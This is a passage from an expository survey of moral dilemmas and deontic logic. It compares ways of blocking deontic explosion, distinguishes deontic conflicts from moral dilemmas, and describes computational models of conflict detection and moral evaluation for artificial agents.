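The clerk's manual passes this test because, in a world with no forms on Fridays, he can keep every form in the blue folder and keep the folder empty on Fridays. A manual that required him to keep the folder both locked and unlocked at all times would fail, because he could not comply in any world where the folder exists. The rule that people should keep their promises also passes, because in some possible world nobody makes promises that conflict. David's predicament therefore does not show that his moral code is inconsistent.

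Marcus's definition does not refute the two arguments above. They start from what David ought to do in his actual situation, and the existence of a possible world without the conflict does not make any of their premises false. Marcus therefore needs a separate way to block them, and Vaz and Maruchi report that she weakens the principles of deontic logic, including agglomeration.

Her definition also does not solve the problem of guidance. Knowing that clients never lie in some possible world does not help an attorney whose client has just committed perjury. McConnell suspects that Kant, Mill and Ross knew that a theory could generate dilemmas without being inconsistent, but would still have been disturbed by dilemmas. They wanted a theory to sort a person's options into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. A theory can fail to do this by requiring incompatible actions, or by having what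 Thomas Hill calls "gaps", situations for which it recommends nothing.

A programmer might check a rulebook for consistency in Marcus's sense. If the rulebook passes, there are some circumstances in which an agent could follow every rule, but the agent may still face others in which it cannot.

### Deontic explosion

In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so in standard deontic logic a single conflict makes every sentence provable. According to Maksimović (2025), in *Normative conflicts in deontic logic*, it is widely held that formalising dilemmas in this system can trivialise the whole set of moral principles.

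Deleting axiom D does not solve the problem. In the example of the man who made incompatible promises about meeting Jones, j is again "he meets Jones", and X can be any sentence.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oj | the promise to Jones |
| 2 | O¬j | the other promise |
| 3 | O(j ∧ ¬j) | from 1 and 2, by agglomeration |
| 4 | □((j ∧ ¬j) → X) | a contradiction entails everything |
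| 5 | OX | from 3 and 4, by inheritance |

Logicians call this result deontic explosion. X could be "he burns down the town hall" or "he does not burn down the town hall".

Suppose a household robot does whatever its theorem prover shows to be obligatory. One resident tells it to sound the alarm at seven, and another tells it not to. The robot can now prove that it ought to sound the alarm, that it ought to let the bath overflow, and that it ought not to let the bath overflow. What it does depends on which proof it finds first. If its programmer has also told it never to do anything forbidden, it has no acceptable action left, because even standing still is forbidden. Peterson (2020), in *How to Act?*, concludes that a logic of norms for artificial agents must avoid explosion, because conflicts of obligation do happen and an agent that reasoned this way could then do anything.

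### The alternative-service test

It is easy to block explosion by throwing out most of the rules of inference, but then the logic will be useless for ordinary reasoning. Logicians therefore also test a repair on an argument that it ought to preserve. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or do civilian service. Suppose that his religion forbids him to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to do civilian service. With f for fighting and s for service, the argument is:

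O(f ∨ s), O¬f, therefore Os.

In standard deontic logic, Os follows from O(f ∨ s) and O¬f in two steps. Agglomeration gives O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f). Since (f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f entails s, inheritance then gives Os.

These are the same two principles that produced the explosion. A logic cannot even keep inheritance in full and accept the alternative-service argument for every pair of obligations. From Oj, inheritance gives O(j ∨ X). Combined with O¬j, this gives OX by an argument of the same form as Smith's. A successful repair must therefore distinguish Smith, whose obligations are compatible, from the man who made two incompatible promises.

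### Giving up agglomeration

On Williams's view, David ought to call his wife and ought to call his friend, but it does not follow that he ought to do both. A good reason is that nobody can do both A and ¬A, so it is hard to see how anyone could be obliged to, even if he has one obligation to do A and another not to. Without agglomeration, the agglomeration argument fails at line 4 and the explosion fails at line 3. The inheritance argument still works, so this repair needs a second change, usually either dropping deontic consistency or restricting inheritance.

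If the logic keeps inheritance, it can still draw conclusions from one obligation at a time. For example, the father who ought to take his child to hospital ought to leave the house. The logic blocks explosion, but it fails the alternative-service test because Smith's argument depends on combining two obligations, which the logic cannot do.

Van Fraassen considered a less drastic rule, which he called Consistent Aggregation. As van der Torre and Tan explain it, one may combine OA and OB into O(A ∧ B) only if A ∧ B is consistent. This rule lets Smith combine his two obligations, since he can do civilian service without fighting, but it blocks the derivation of O(j ∧ ¬j).

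But explosion still follows by the other route. Inheritance still takes us from Oj to O(j ∨ X). As long as X can happen without j, (j ∨ X) ∧ ¬j is consistent, so the rule lets us combine O(j ∨ X) with O¬j and derive OX. Giordani gives this derivation for reasons instead of obligations, showing that someone with a reason to do something and a reason not to do it has a reason to do anything that is possible without it. If X can happen only together with j, the same argument starting from O¬j also gives OX, so everything possible becomes obligatory.

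According to van der Torre and Tan, van Fraassen wondered whether he needed a language for talking about the imperatives themselves. Such a language would help in this example, because O(j ∨ X) comes entirely from the promise to Jones and so should not be combined with the conflicting promise.

### Restricting inheritance

Lou Goble, whose papers include *A logic for deontic dilemmas* (2005), restricts inheritance. In his logic, if A entails B, then

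PA → (OA → OB).

One may therefore infer that the logical consequences of an obligatory act are obligatory only if the act is also permitted. This condition fails in a conflict. The man who made two promises ought not to meet Jones, so meeting Jones is not permitted, and O(j ∨ X) does not follow from Oj. If the logic keeps the rule of necessitation, j ∧ ¬j is forbidden, so the direct derivation of explosion also fails.

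Smith's argument works with one more premise. Agglomeration gives O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f), which is equivalent to O(s ∧ ¬f). Deriving Os from this requires the premise that Smith may do civilian service without fighting. That is surely true, but the logic cannot derive it from the absence of a stated prohibition. A programmer would have to list permissions as well as obligations, or have the program assume there is no conflict until it finds one. Adaptive deontic logics do the latter. Robaldo and Pozzato explain in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* that these logics treat conflicts as "abnormalities" and store them in a separate set during a derivation.

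If agglomeration is unrestricted, the man who made two promises also has the impossible obligation O(j ∧ ¬j), which violates "ought implies can". A logician can avoid this by restricting agglomeration as well.

A less obvious problem arises in David's case. Suppose that the restricted principle covers physical necessity as well as logical entailment, and that David may call either person. Since he may call his wife, and calling her rules out calling his friend, it follows that he ought not to call his friend. This contradicts the assumption that he may call either person. So a philosopher who thinks that a person in a dilemma may choose either option would contradict herself if she wrote David's case in this logic.

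### Defaults and the two readings

John Horty's approach comes closer to the language that van Fraassen was looking for. It begins with a set of defaults, which are rules for drawing a conclusion unless something stands in the way. "Birds fly" is the textbook example. In Horty's deontic logic, defaults represent the reasons from which obligations come. David has two:

- d₁: David promised to call his wife, so he calls her (A).
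- d₂: David promised to call his friend, so he calls him (B).

The facts also include his two promises and ¬(A ∧ B). To build an extension, one applies as many defaults as possible without contradicting the facts or each other, then adds whatever follows logically. Starting with d₁ gives A. Since David cannot make both calls, ¬B follows, which blocks d₂. Starting with d₂ blocks d₁ in the same way.

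| | Extension from d₁ | Extension from d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked default | d₂ | d₁ |
| Contains | A, ¬B, A ∨ B | B, ¬A, A ∨ B |
| Does not contain | B, A ∧ B | A, A ∧ B |

Two readings turn these extensions into obligations. On the conflict reading, something is obligatory if at least one extension contains it. This gives OA, OB, O¬A and O¬B, but not O(A ∧ B). On the disjunctive reading, something is obligatory only if every extension contains it. Neither A nor B meets that standard, so David's only obligation about whom to call is O(A ∨ B). The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* compares the two readings to "credulous" and "skeptical" ways of reasoning with defaults in general.

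The readings correspond to the two sides of the philosophical dispute. Brink adopts the disjunctive reading when he claims that a person in an insoluble conflict ought only to do one thing or the other. A program that used this reading would find no conflict among David's obligations. Horty's logic makes both positions precise but gives no reason to prefer either. Agglomeration and deontic consistency fail on the conflict reading. Both hold on the disjunctive reading, but there a reason that nothing outweighs does not always produce an obligation.

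In Smith's case, Os holds on either reading. His defaults support f ∨ s and ¬f, which are compatible, so there is only one extension, and it contains s.

The case of the man who made two promises has two extensions, one with j and the other with ¬j. The first also contains j ∨ X, but ¬j is only in the second, so neither extension contains both of the formulas needed to derive X. If X is unrelated to his promises, neither extension contains it. Horty's logic therefore blocks explosion and keeps Smith's inference. Unlike Goble's, it needs no extra premise about what Smith may do.

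It has a different drawback, because its results depend on how the programmer divides obligations into defaults. Suppose David promised his wife that he would call her and also buy milk. If a single default covers both, then the extension in which he calls his friend contains nothing about milk, and on the disjunctive reading he has no obligation to buy any. If calling and buying milk are separate defaults, both extensions include buying milk, so he ought to buy it.

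New information can also remove an obligation, which never happens in standard deontic logic. If Smith learns that his religion forbids civilian service too, there is an extension without s, and on the disjunctive reading he is no longer obligated to serve. This seems right, but it means that an agent has to work out its obligations again whenever it learns something relevant, rather than just adding to a stored list.

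### Paraconsistent deontic logics

Another way to stop explosion is to keep the principles about obligation mostly unchanged and change the underlying logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not entail everything, so the step from j ∧ ¬j to X at line 4 fails. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli proposed the first deontic logic of this kind in 1986.

Later systems add an operator, ⊟, that restores explosion where it is wanted. If ⊟A, OA and O¬A are all true, everything is obligatory, but OA and O¬A alone do not have that effect. Vaz and Maruchi compare several such systems and prefer one called DPI. They read ⊟A as "A describes an action in a non-dilemmatic situation". On their account of Sophie's case, she ought to save her daughter and also ought not to, because saving her means giving up her son. Since the situation is a dilemma, ⊟ does not apply, and her conflicting obligations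 do not make everything obligatory.

If someone mistakenly applies ⊟ to Sophie's case, DPI makes every action obligatory but does not make every sentence true. In SDPI, a closely related system, the same mistake makes every sentence true. Vaz and Maruchi also point out that a philosopher who denies that there are dilemmas can assume ⊟A for every A, so both sides can state their disagreement in the same logic.

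*Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's* (Vaz and Coniglio, 2025) examines how strong a conflict such a logic can hold. The paper extends da Costa and Carnielli's system, C₁ᴰ, to a hierarchy of systems. C₁ᴰ has a weak negation, ¬, and a strong negation, ~, which behaves classically. It can hold a "weak" dilemma, in which OA and O¬A are both true. Vaz and Coniglio's example is a student who has a class on Friday night and is offered a ticket to what may be a favourite band's last concert. But C₁ᴰ explodes if OA and O~A are both true, and they think Sophie's dilemma is of this stronger kind.

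Systems further up the hierarchy can hold some conflicts that C₁ᴰ cannot, but each has its own classical negation, and a conflict written with that negation still explodes, so moving up only raises the limit. It is also unclear what the limit corresponds to in real life. The concert and Sophie's choice examples differ in how much is at stake, and higher stakes do not obviously change the meaning of "not". Vaz and Coniglio leave the question of whether the distinction matters in actual situations to later work.

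Vaz Silva and Skurt (2026), in *Modal Extensions for CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics*, start with far fewer principles. In standard deontic logic, the acceptable worlds determine what is obligatory, whereas in their semantics each world comes with a list of the propositions that are obligatory there, and the list need not follow any pattern. The basic logic guarantees only that if two sentences are provably equivalent, one is obligatory exactly when the other is. Agglomeration and inheritance hold only if a logician adds them.

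Conflicts do not explode in this logic, even in the version where an ordinary contradiction entails everything. Vaz Silva and Skurt intend it for what they call genuine dilemmas, in which both obligations hold all things considered and neither can be set aside as defeasible. They acknowledge that the approach has "a high price", namely accepting that contradictions occur, at least some that come from obligations.

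Paraconsistent logics do badly on the alternative-service test. Inferring s from f ∨ s and ¬f requires ruling out that f and ¬f are both true, a possibility these logics deliberately allow. DPI therefore cannot derive Smith's obligation to do civilian service. Adding ⊟f does not help, because ⊟f matters only if fighting is both obligatory and forbidden, and Smith has no obligation to fight.

Another system, DmbC, can derive Os if one adds the premise that it ought to be that f is consistent. But Vaz and Maruchi reject DmbC because they find no sensible moral reading of this premise. On one common interpretation, it would mean that somebody morally ought to establish conclusively whether Smith fights. Vaz Silva and Skurt's basic logic fails the test at an earlier step because it cannot combine Smith's two obligations.

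Adding "ought implies can" to DPI creates another problem, because the agglomeration argument then implies that David both can and cannot make the two calls. DPI does not explode, but the contradiction is about what is possible rather than what he ought to do. Vaz and Maruchi accept it as a true contradiction, provided that there really are dilemmas. Most people would find it easier to give up "ought implies can". Vaz and Coniglio also note that the "not" in "cannot do both" may be classical, in which case paraconsistent logic alone would not solve the problem.

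| Repair | Main principle given up | Blocks explosion | Keeps Smith's inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agglomeration | Agglomeration, usually with deontic consistency | Yes | No |
| Consistent Aggregation | Agglomeration for incompatible acts | No | Yes |
| Goble's restriction | Inheritance from acts that are not permitted | Yes | Yes, if he may serve without fighting |
| Horty, conflict reading | Agglomeration and deontic consistency | Yes | Yes |
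| Horty, disjunctive reading | The step from an unoutweighed reason to an obligation | Yes | Yes |
| DPI | A contradiction entails everything | Yes, unless ⊟ applies | No |
| Vaz Silva and Skurt's basic logic | Agglomeration and inheritance | Yes | No |

### What programs can compute

None of these repairs determines whom David should call. Peterson makes the same point about a logic he helped develop, which avoids explosion in another way. When two obligations conflict, the logic blocks the bad inferences, but someone outside the system still has to decide which obligation takes priority.

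Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, have the programmer set the priorities in advance. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver computes the sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. Weak constraints are rules that an answer set may break at a penalty, and the solver minimises the penalty at the highest priority level first. In their version of the sick child case, the obligation to help the child is at level 3 and the obligation to meet a friend for dinner is at level 2. The solver finds one answer set, which contains only the obligation to help.

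Their program keeps the rule that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, and it discards any answer set in which the agent fails to do something obligatory. If David's two promises had the same level and weight, the solver would therefore return two answer sets, each containing one obligation, much like Horty's two extensions.

Incomparable obligations are harder for this method because it can rank them anyway. The programmer states which obligations outrank which, and the method gives the lowest level to those that outrank nothing. Suppose David's promise to call his wife outranks a promise to water the plants, while his promise to call his friend is comparable with neither. The promises to call his friend and to water the plants both get the lowest level, and the promise to call his wife gets the next one up. The program then selects the call to his wife, although the programmer never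 ranked the two calls against each other.

Robaldo and Pozzato's program detects conflicts between obligations and leaves people to resolve them. It uses an extension of RDF, a standard format for exchanging data on the web. In one of their examples, people must leave a building because of a fire inside and must not leave it because of a sandstorm outside. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. Most conflict-tolerant logics treat it as consistent but cannot mark it as a conflict. Robaldo and Pozzato's program records the conflict explicitly, so that legislators can find such pairs of obligations in the law and remove them.

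The system can also use facts about the world. If a driver must pay £3 at a parking meter that accepts only cash, the system infers that he must pay in cash. If a new law then prohibits cash payments, he cannot comply with both rules, and Robaldo and Pozzato suggest that perhaps he should not be punished for breaking one of them.

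## Telling a moral dilemma from a deontic conflict

The formulas OA, OB and ¬◇(A ∧ B) describe both Sophie's situation and that of the driver at the cash-only parking meter. Hardly anyone would call the driver's situation a moral dilemma, so the formulas must leave out something that distinguishes the two cases.

A deontic conflict is a property of a set of norms, whereas a moral dilemma is a property of an agent's situation. The two parking rules conflict from the day the second one comes into force, even if nobody parks there, and a lawyer can find the conflict by reading them. Sophie's dilemma exists only because of the options a guard has left her.

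There is no standard statement of this difference, and the one just given combines how several authors use the terms. Straßer (2010) defines a deontic conflict simply as obligations that nobody can fulfil together. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) say that two norms conflict in a context if some behaviour falls under both and they give it incompatible statuses. For example, your sister might tell you not to help her cook and also to help her cook the vegetables.

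Lou Goble's usage fits the synthesis less well. In *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, he takes the standard definition of a moral dilemma, drops the condition about overriding and the restriction to moral requirements, and uses the result to define a normative conflict. His definition therefore describes a conflict in terms of someone's situation rather than a set of norms. In his example, Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon and ought to attend a committee meeting at the same time.

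One can reconcile the two usages by saying that Goble describes a conflict that somebody actually faces. Hansson, in *The Varieties of Permission*, gives a reason to recognise conflicts before anyone faces them. Suppose a legal code lets employers hire and fire as they please, and parliament then adds a right not to suffer discrimination. Both rules stay in the code, and people settle the conflict case by case as it arises, perhaps in different ways. Strictly, this example falls outside the definition of a deontic conflict, because an employer who never discriminates complies with both rules. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) adopts Hamner Hill's taxonomy, which classes a clash between a permission and an imperative as a "collision", not a "contradiction".

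### Five points of comparison

The criteria in this table come from different authors, who do not present them together.

| | Deontic conflict | Moral dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirements | Any, including law, contracts and games | Morality, on each side |
| Priority | One obligation may outrank the other | Neither requirement overrides the other |
| Abilities | Nobody subject to the obligations can fulfil them all | The agent can fulfil each requirement but not all |
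| Knowledge | Makes no difference | Disputed |
| Loss | Some norm goes unmet, perhaps at no moral cost | Some moral requirement goes unmet |

Goble supplies one criterion, the source of the conflicting requirements. He is interested in normative conflicts of any kind, including those in law, games, prudence and courtesy, and he adds that the requirements of one domain may conflict with those of another. Such mixed cases are easy to misclassify. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Sophocles's play, Antigone ought to bury her brother and ought to obey the city's ruler, who forbids it. If she has a moral duty to obey rulers, both requirements are moral. If her duty to obey is only legal, law and morality conflict, but she is not in a moral dilemma.

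Goble points out that a conflict need not involve a difficult choice, since one obligation can take priority. If the meeting is crucial and Ada's son is a bit afraid of the circus, she should go to the meeting. Goble calls such a conflict "resolvable", but he holds that she still ought, in the relevant sense, to do both. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, a book chapter about norms of belief, uses priority to separate conflicts from dilemmas. It argues that many normative conflicts are not dilemmas, and that in a genuine dilemma neither norm takes precedence over the other.

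In the chapter, one norm can take precedence over another without overriding it. In its example, George has promised to call a colleague at a certain time but doesn't care about the promise, and he takes a nap that he expects to make him late. His watch is fast, so he calls exactly on time. Someone who cared about keeping promises would have trusted the watch and called too early. George therefore could not both keep his promise and do what a promise-keeper would do. The chapter argues that neither norm outweighs the other, but that this is not a dilemma because the norm of keeping promises is basic and the other derives from it. As evidence, it notes that people would say George had good moral luck.

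Rules made by people often come with further ways to settle a conflict. Olson and colleagues list three that software commonly uses: preferring the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. If your sister told you weeks ago not to help and has just asked for help, you should help, because her request is more recent. None of these methods works for Sophie, whose two requirements come from a single precept.

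The ability criterion matters because a change in an agent's abilities may remove a dilemma without changing any norm. Suppose a care robot must hold a falling patient and, at the same moment, press an alarm to save another. It may face a dilemma if it has only one arm, but a second arm would let it do both. By contrast, no extra equipment would let a robot keep a door both locked and unlocked at the same time.

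Definitions of a moral dilemma differ on whether the agent's knowledge matters. The standard definition concerns only the requirements and the agent's abilities, but Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, hold that an agent faces a dilemma only if she consciously chooses between the outcomes. In one of their cases, one action will kill Alice and another will kill Bob, but the agent cannot tell which is which. They say she faces no dilemma, because she cannot consciously choose to kill either person. A deontic conflict, by contrast, exists whether or not the agent knows about it, so a driver who has never heard of the ban on cash is still subject to two incompatible rules.

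The criterion of loss is the weakest of the five. Azevedo argues that it cannot distinguish legal dilemmas from other legal conflicts, since preferring one norm always means sacrificing another. She also rejects inevitable wrongdoing as a criterion in law. Legal positivists hold that the content of law depends on social facts and not on its merits, so for them an agent's inevitable wrongdoing may be irrelevant. She concludes that if lawyers use the term "legal dilemma" at all, it should mean that the agent has no rational way to choose.

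Her argument has less force in ethics, where we can ask whether the loss has any moral weight. That question rules out the parking meter case as a moral dilemma, but not the case of Ross's promise-breaker, who still owes amends. The criterion of priority is needed to rule out his case.

### Four cases

A case may involve a deontic conflict, a moral dilemma, both or neither. The arrangement of these four combinations below is again a synthesis.

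| | Deontic conflict | No deontic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemma | Sophie, if she ought to save each child | A forced choice between two deaths, under no norm or under O(A ∨ B) alone |
| No moral dilemma | A robot whose site rules tell it to keep left and to keep right | Plato's borrower, once preventing harm has overridden repaying the debt |

In the simplest case, one site manual requires the robot to keep left in an empty corridor and another requires it to keep right. The robot must break a rule, but it will harm nobody, and the site manager can solve the problem by deleting a line from one of the manuals.

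Sophie's place in the table depends on how one reads her obligations. On the conflict reading, she faces both a deontic conflict and a dilemma. On the disjunctive reading, she can do everything she ought to do, so there is no deontic conflict and her case moves to the top right cell, although her predicament is the same.

By the standard definition, the top right cell is empty, because a dilemma must involve at least two conflicting requirements. The cell has members only if "dilemma" more broadly means a forced choice with something of great moral weight at stake on each side. A designer has a practical reason to keep this cell, because a program that looks only for conflicting obligations will report nothing unusual when no norm applies, even if someone is about to die.

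Plato's borrower belongs in the bottom right cell only if O stands for all-things-considered obligations. Goble also counts resolvable conflicts, so on his usage the borrower belongs with the robot in the bottom left cell. Anyone labelling cases therefore has to say whether the label applies before or after weighing the obligations.

### Moral conflict as a planning problem

A program can recognise a forced choice without any obligations if its definition refers to what the agent can bring about. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, give such a definition for robots. In their framework, a value is a formula about how things go over time, such as "nothing dangerous ever happens". A moral problem has three parts:

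- Ω, the set of values;
- γ, the action theory, which states what each action makes true or false, and under what conditions;
- s₀, the initial state.

For any plan π, Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) is the set of values in Ω that the plan satisfies. The problem is a moral conflict if there is no plan, of any length, for which

Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) = Ω.

In their example, a robot is delivering blood in a hospital and someone is in its way. The robot can ask the person to move and wait for them to do so, or it can sound an air-horn. Asking causes a delay, while the horn annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot has two values, never to be dangerous and never to be annoying, and two goals, to reach its destination and to get there without delay. The table shows what each plan achieves when the robot is far from the theatre.

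| Plan | Never dangerous | Never annoying | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sound the horn, then move | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If all four count as values, this is a moral conflict, because no plan satisfies them all. If the corridor were clear, the robot could move, and there would be no conflict.

This conflict depends on the initial state, but Grandi and colleagues also define two kinds that do not. A physical conflict arises from every initial state, given what the robot can do. For example, a robot that cannot move doors has a physical conflict if it values a certain door being open at some time and shut at some time, but a robot with an arm could satisfy both. A logical conflict arises whatever the initial state and whatever the robot can do. For example, no robot could satisfy both "the door is always open" and "the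 door is shut at some time".

These levels make the contrast between norms and situations more precise. A logical conflict depends only on the set of values, while some conflicts also depend on the initial state, and so on the agent's situation.

Neither kind has to be a moral dilemma. Grandi and colleagues call any clash of values a "moral conflict", even if some or all of the values are not moral. The hospital robot's two actual values are compatible, since asking satisfies both. They clash only with its goal of avoiding delay, so the case is closer to a clash between duty and self-interest, unless a delay would harm a patient.

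The definition also has no condition about overriding, because priorities come in later. A robot that only minimised the number of values it gave up could not choose between killing someone and leaving a door open, since each gives up one value. Grandi and colleagues therefore rank values in levels and compare plans at the highest level first. A number called the "degree of morality" determines where the robot's goals enter the ranking. If they rank below both values, the hospital robot asks. If they rank above not being annoying, as they might during urgent surgery, it sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre, it asks in either case, because avoiding danger still ranks first.

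Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Detection is hard because showing that no plan works is as hard as finding one that does, but a computer can compare two given plans quickly. The framework also assumes a single agent whose actions have predictable effects in a known environment, and it does not easily express values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees.

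### The dilemma modality

Naumov and Yew also do without obligations, but they define a dilemma by the choices an agent has in a game. For one agent a, they write [a : φ₁, …, φₙ] to mean that a faces a dilemma between the statements φ₁ to φₙ. This is true in a state if two conditions hold:

- every action open to a guarantees that some particular statement in the list will be true;
- no shorter list made from the same statements has this property.

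The second condition keeps out irrelevant statements. Without it, one could add "it rains" to any dilemma.

Suppose the agent can go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob. If p stands for "Alice dies", going left guarantees p and going right guarantees ¬p, so [a : p, ¬p] is true. Now add a neutral action that kills one of them at random. This action guarantees neither p nor ¬p, so [a : p, ¬p] is false. According to Naumov and Yew, the agent no longer faces a dilemma because she can avoid deciding who dies.

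Naumov and Yew show that a common notion of blame cannot define a dilemma, because it cannot distinguish the game with two actions from the game with three. On this notion, an agent is blameworthy for an outcome if it happens and she had an action that would have prevented it. So it cannot be used to define a dilemma as a situation in which the agent will be to blame whatever she does.

In both games, the agent is to blame if Alice dies, because she could have gone right, and if Bob dies, because she could have gone left. She is never to blame for the fact that one of them dies, since she could not have prevented that. The neutral action can lead to either death, so it prevents only what would be false in both outcomes, and going left or right already prevents that. Adding it therefore doesn't change what she is to blame for, so every formula built from p, the ordinary connectives and the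 blame operator has the same truth value in both games when the same person dies. Since [a : p, ¬p] is true in one game and false in the other, no such formula can define it.

Under this definition, Sophie would no longer face a dilemma if the guard let a coin decide, although many people would say that she still ought to save each child. The modality also does not depend on moral content, so it applies even to someone who must drink either tea or coffee. The modeller therefore has to choose statements that matter morally.

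Naumov and Yew can include priorities by limiting how much an agent may sacrifice. Suppose a car has four options, which would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people. The sacrifice in each option is the number of deaths above the unavoidable minimum of five, so the sacrifices are 0, 4, 0 and 2. If the limit is zero, only the two options that kill five people remain.

In a longer example, a self-driving car is heading for four pedestrians. If it pulls right, it will kill its own passengers and some people on a bus. If it does not, either the pedestrians will die or there will be another fatal collision, depending on what a second car does. A Mercedes-Benz manager said that the company's cars should save the people inside first, though the company later retracted this policy. Under the policy, the car may not pull right, so it no longer faces a dilemma. This limit on its options has much the same effect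 as the condition about overriding in the standard definition, but it comes from the designer or the manufacturer and may have no moral justification.

### Should the terms be merged?

Many logicians would consider the distinction unnecessary. They use "moral dilemma" for OA ∧ O¬A, or for David's pattern of two obligations that he cannot fulfil together. Vaz and Coniglio follow an argument that moral dilemmas are the best application for paraconsistent deontic logics, because these logics deal with conflicting obligations directly. Some philosophers use the term just as broadly, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent's obligations conflict. Goble used "dilemmas" in the title of his 2004 paper, *A Proposal for Dealing with Deontic Dilemmas*, but his later chapter usually uses "normative conflicts".

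Some authors in machine ethics set the question aside. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which any decision means "overriding one of our principles". They call this definition "the usual one, not the logic one", and then turn to how different ethical theories judge the options. Their definition has no condition about priority, so it covers the father who misses lunch to save his choking child.

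The main advantage of merging the terms is that one theory covers both moral and non-moral conflicts. Deontic explosion, for example, is as much a problem for parking rules as for promises. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) adopts Goble's definition for an artificial agent and avoids explosion by having the agent work out which of its obligations it can obey together. The agent starts with the norms of highest priority and chooses the compatible set with the greatest total weight. It doesn't need to distinguish moral norms from other norms, which is useful because people often disagree about which norms are moral.

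But merging the two categories hides a difference in how people should respond. If two site rules conflict, someone can rewrite them. Goble calls this escaping from a conflict rather than resolving it, and says Ada could likewise escape hers by resigning from the committee. But no change to a rulebook would help Sophie. Merging the categories also makes tests of artificial agents harder to interpret, because an agent could score well on "dilemmas" by handling conflicts in which nothing moral is at stake.

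Another risk is that a principle of deontic logic may seem to settle whether moral dilemmas exist. Brink's arguments rely on the principle that if you ought to do A, and doing B would prevent you from doing A, then you ought not to do B. *Moral Dilemmas and Deontic Logic*, a conference abstract, argues that no way of formalising "would prevent" makes this principle both acceptable and strong enough for his arguments.

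- If it means "if you did B, you would not do A", absurd obligations follow whenever someone fails in a duty. Suppose that David is not going to call his wife whatever he wears. If he kept his coat on, he would not call her, so he ought not to keep it on. By the same reasoning, he ought not to take it off.
- If it means that B strictly implies not doing A, the principle is too weak for Brink's arguments.
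- If it means that B makes A impossible in practice, then people ought to avoid whatever is impossible in practice anyway. Since nobody can live forever, everyone would have an obligation to die.

Even if this criticism is right, it does not affect the agglomeration argument, which does not use the principle. It does show that logicians need to defend how they translate moral language into symbols, which is easy to forget when the same word refers to both the formula and the predicament. A designer would probably do best to use one logic for all conflicts of obligation and record separately which are moral dilemmas.

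### Sorting a new case

The following questions, which combine the criteria above, sort a new case.

1. Which obligations apply to the agent, and where does each come from? If none apply, go to question 6.
2. Can the agent fulfil them all? If so, there is no deontic conflict, so go to question 6. Before answering no, check for options the agent has not noticed, since the case may be a quasi-dilemma.
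3. Is there a moral requirement on each side? If not, the case is a deontic conflict but not a moral dilemma.
4. Can the agent fulfil each of these moral requirements on its own? If not, the case is again only a deontic conflict.
5. Does one requirement override the other? If so, the case is not a dilemma. If nobody knows, the case stays unclassified until someone finds out. If neither overrides the other, it is a moral dilemma by the standard definition.
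6. Will something of great moral weight be lost whatever the agent does? If so, the case is a dilemma in the broad sense only. If not, it is neither a deontic conflict nor a moral dilemma.

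## Deciding whether a situation calls for moral reasoning

Before an agent can classify a situation as a deontic conflict or a moral dilemma, it has to recognize that the situation calls for moral reasoning. A hospital robot may choose between corridors hundreds of times a day, and hardly any of those choices need moral reasoning. Of the few that do, most have a clear answer.

Baum and Slavkovik offer a model for stating this question precisely. In their model, an artificial agent is in a decision situation when it has a finite list of options in some context. Each option has features, called factors, some of which are morally relevant in that context. The agent then goes through three stages.

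- Moral evaluation: the agent identifies the morally relevant factors of each option and compares the options in the light of them. The result may be a score for each option or only a partial ranking.
- Moral assessment: the agent classifies the options as permissible, impermissible, obligatory and so on.
- Moral decision: the agent selects a permissible option and carries it out. Efficiency or a user's tastes may settle the choice here, provided they don't override the moral constraints.

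Judgement, in the sense of classifying options, happens only at the assessment stage. An agent that overlooks a factor during evaluation will classify the options without considering it.

### The "Napalm Girl" example

Baum and Slavkovik illustrate the stages with a content moderation agent. Someone has posted a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons with the photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child in wartime. The agent can censor the post or leave it up.

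Suppose the evaluation gives censoring 3 "moral points" and leaving the post up 4. Whether either option is permissible then depends on the assessment rule. If the rule permits every option with a positive score, the agent is free to choose either and will prefer to leave the post up. If the rule requires at least 4 points, the agent is obligated to leave the post up. If it requires at least 5, neither option is permissible and the agent appears to face a dilemma.

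In a second version, the agent starts from six factors and marks each relevant one as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (○).

| Factor | Censor | Leave up |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of posting | not relevant | not relevant |
| Name of the author | not relevant | not relevant |
| Shows a naked child | + | − |
| Shows a living person | not relevant | not relevant |
| Is in the public domain | ○ | + |
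| Is a historical document | − | + |

Censoring the post has one favourable factor and leaving it up has two. If an option needs two favourable factors to be permissible, the agent must leave the post up. If a single unfavourable factor rules out an option, neither option is permissible.

The example also shows that the result depends on which factors are listed as relevant. Baum and Slavkovik first call it morally salient that the photograph shows a living private individual, but they later omit this factor for both options. Their list for censoring contains only the naked child, although their scoring also counts the loss of a historical document against censoring. If the agent used only the listed factors, nothing would count against censoring, and it would be the only permissible option under the veto rule. When the historical factor is included, neither option is permissible.

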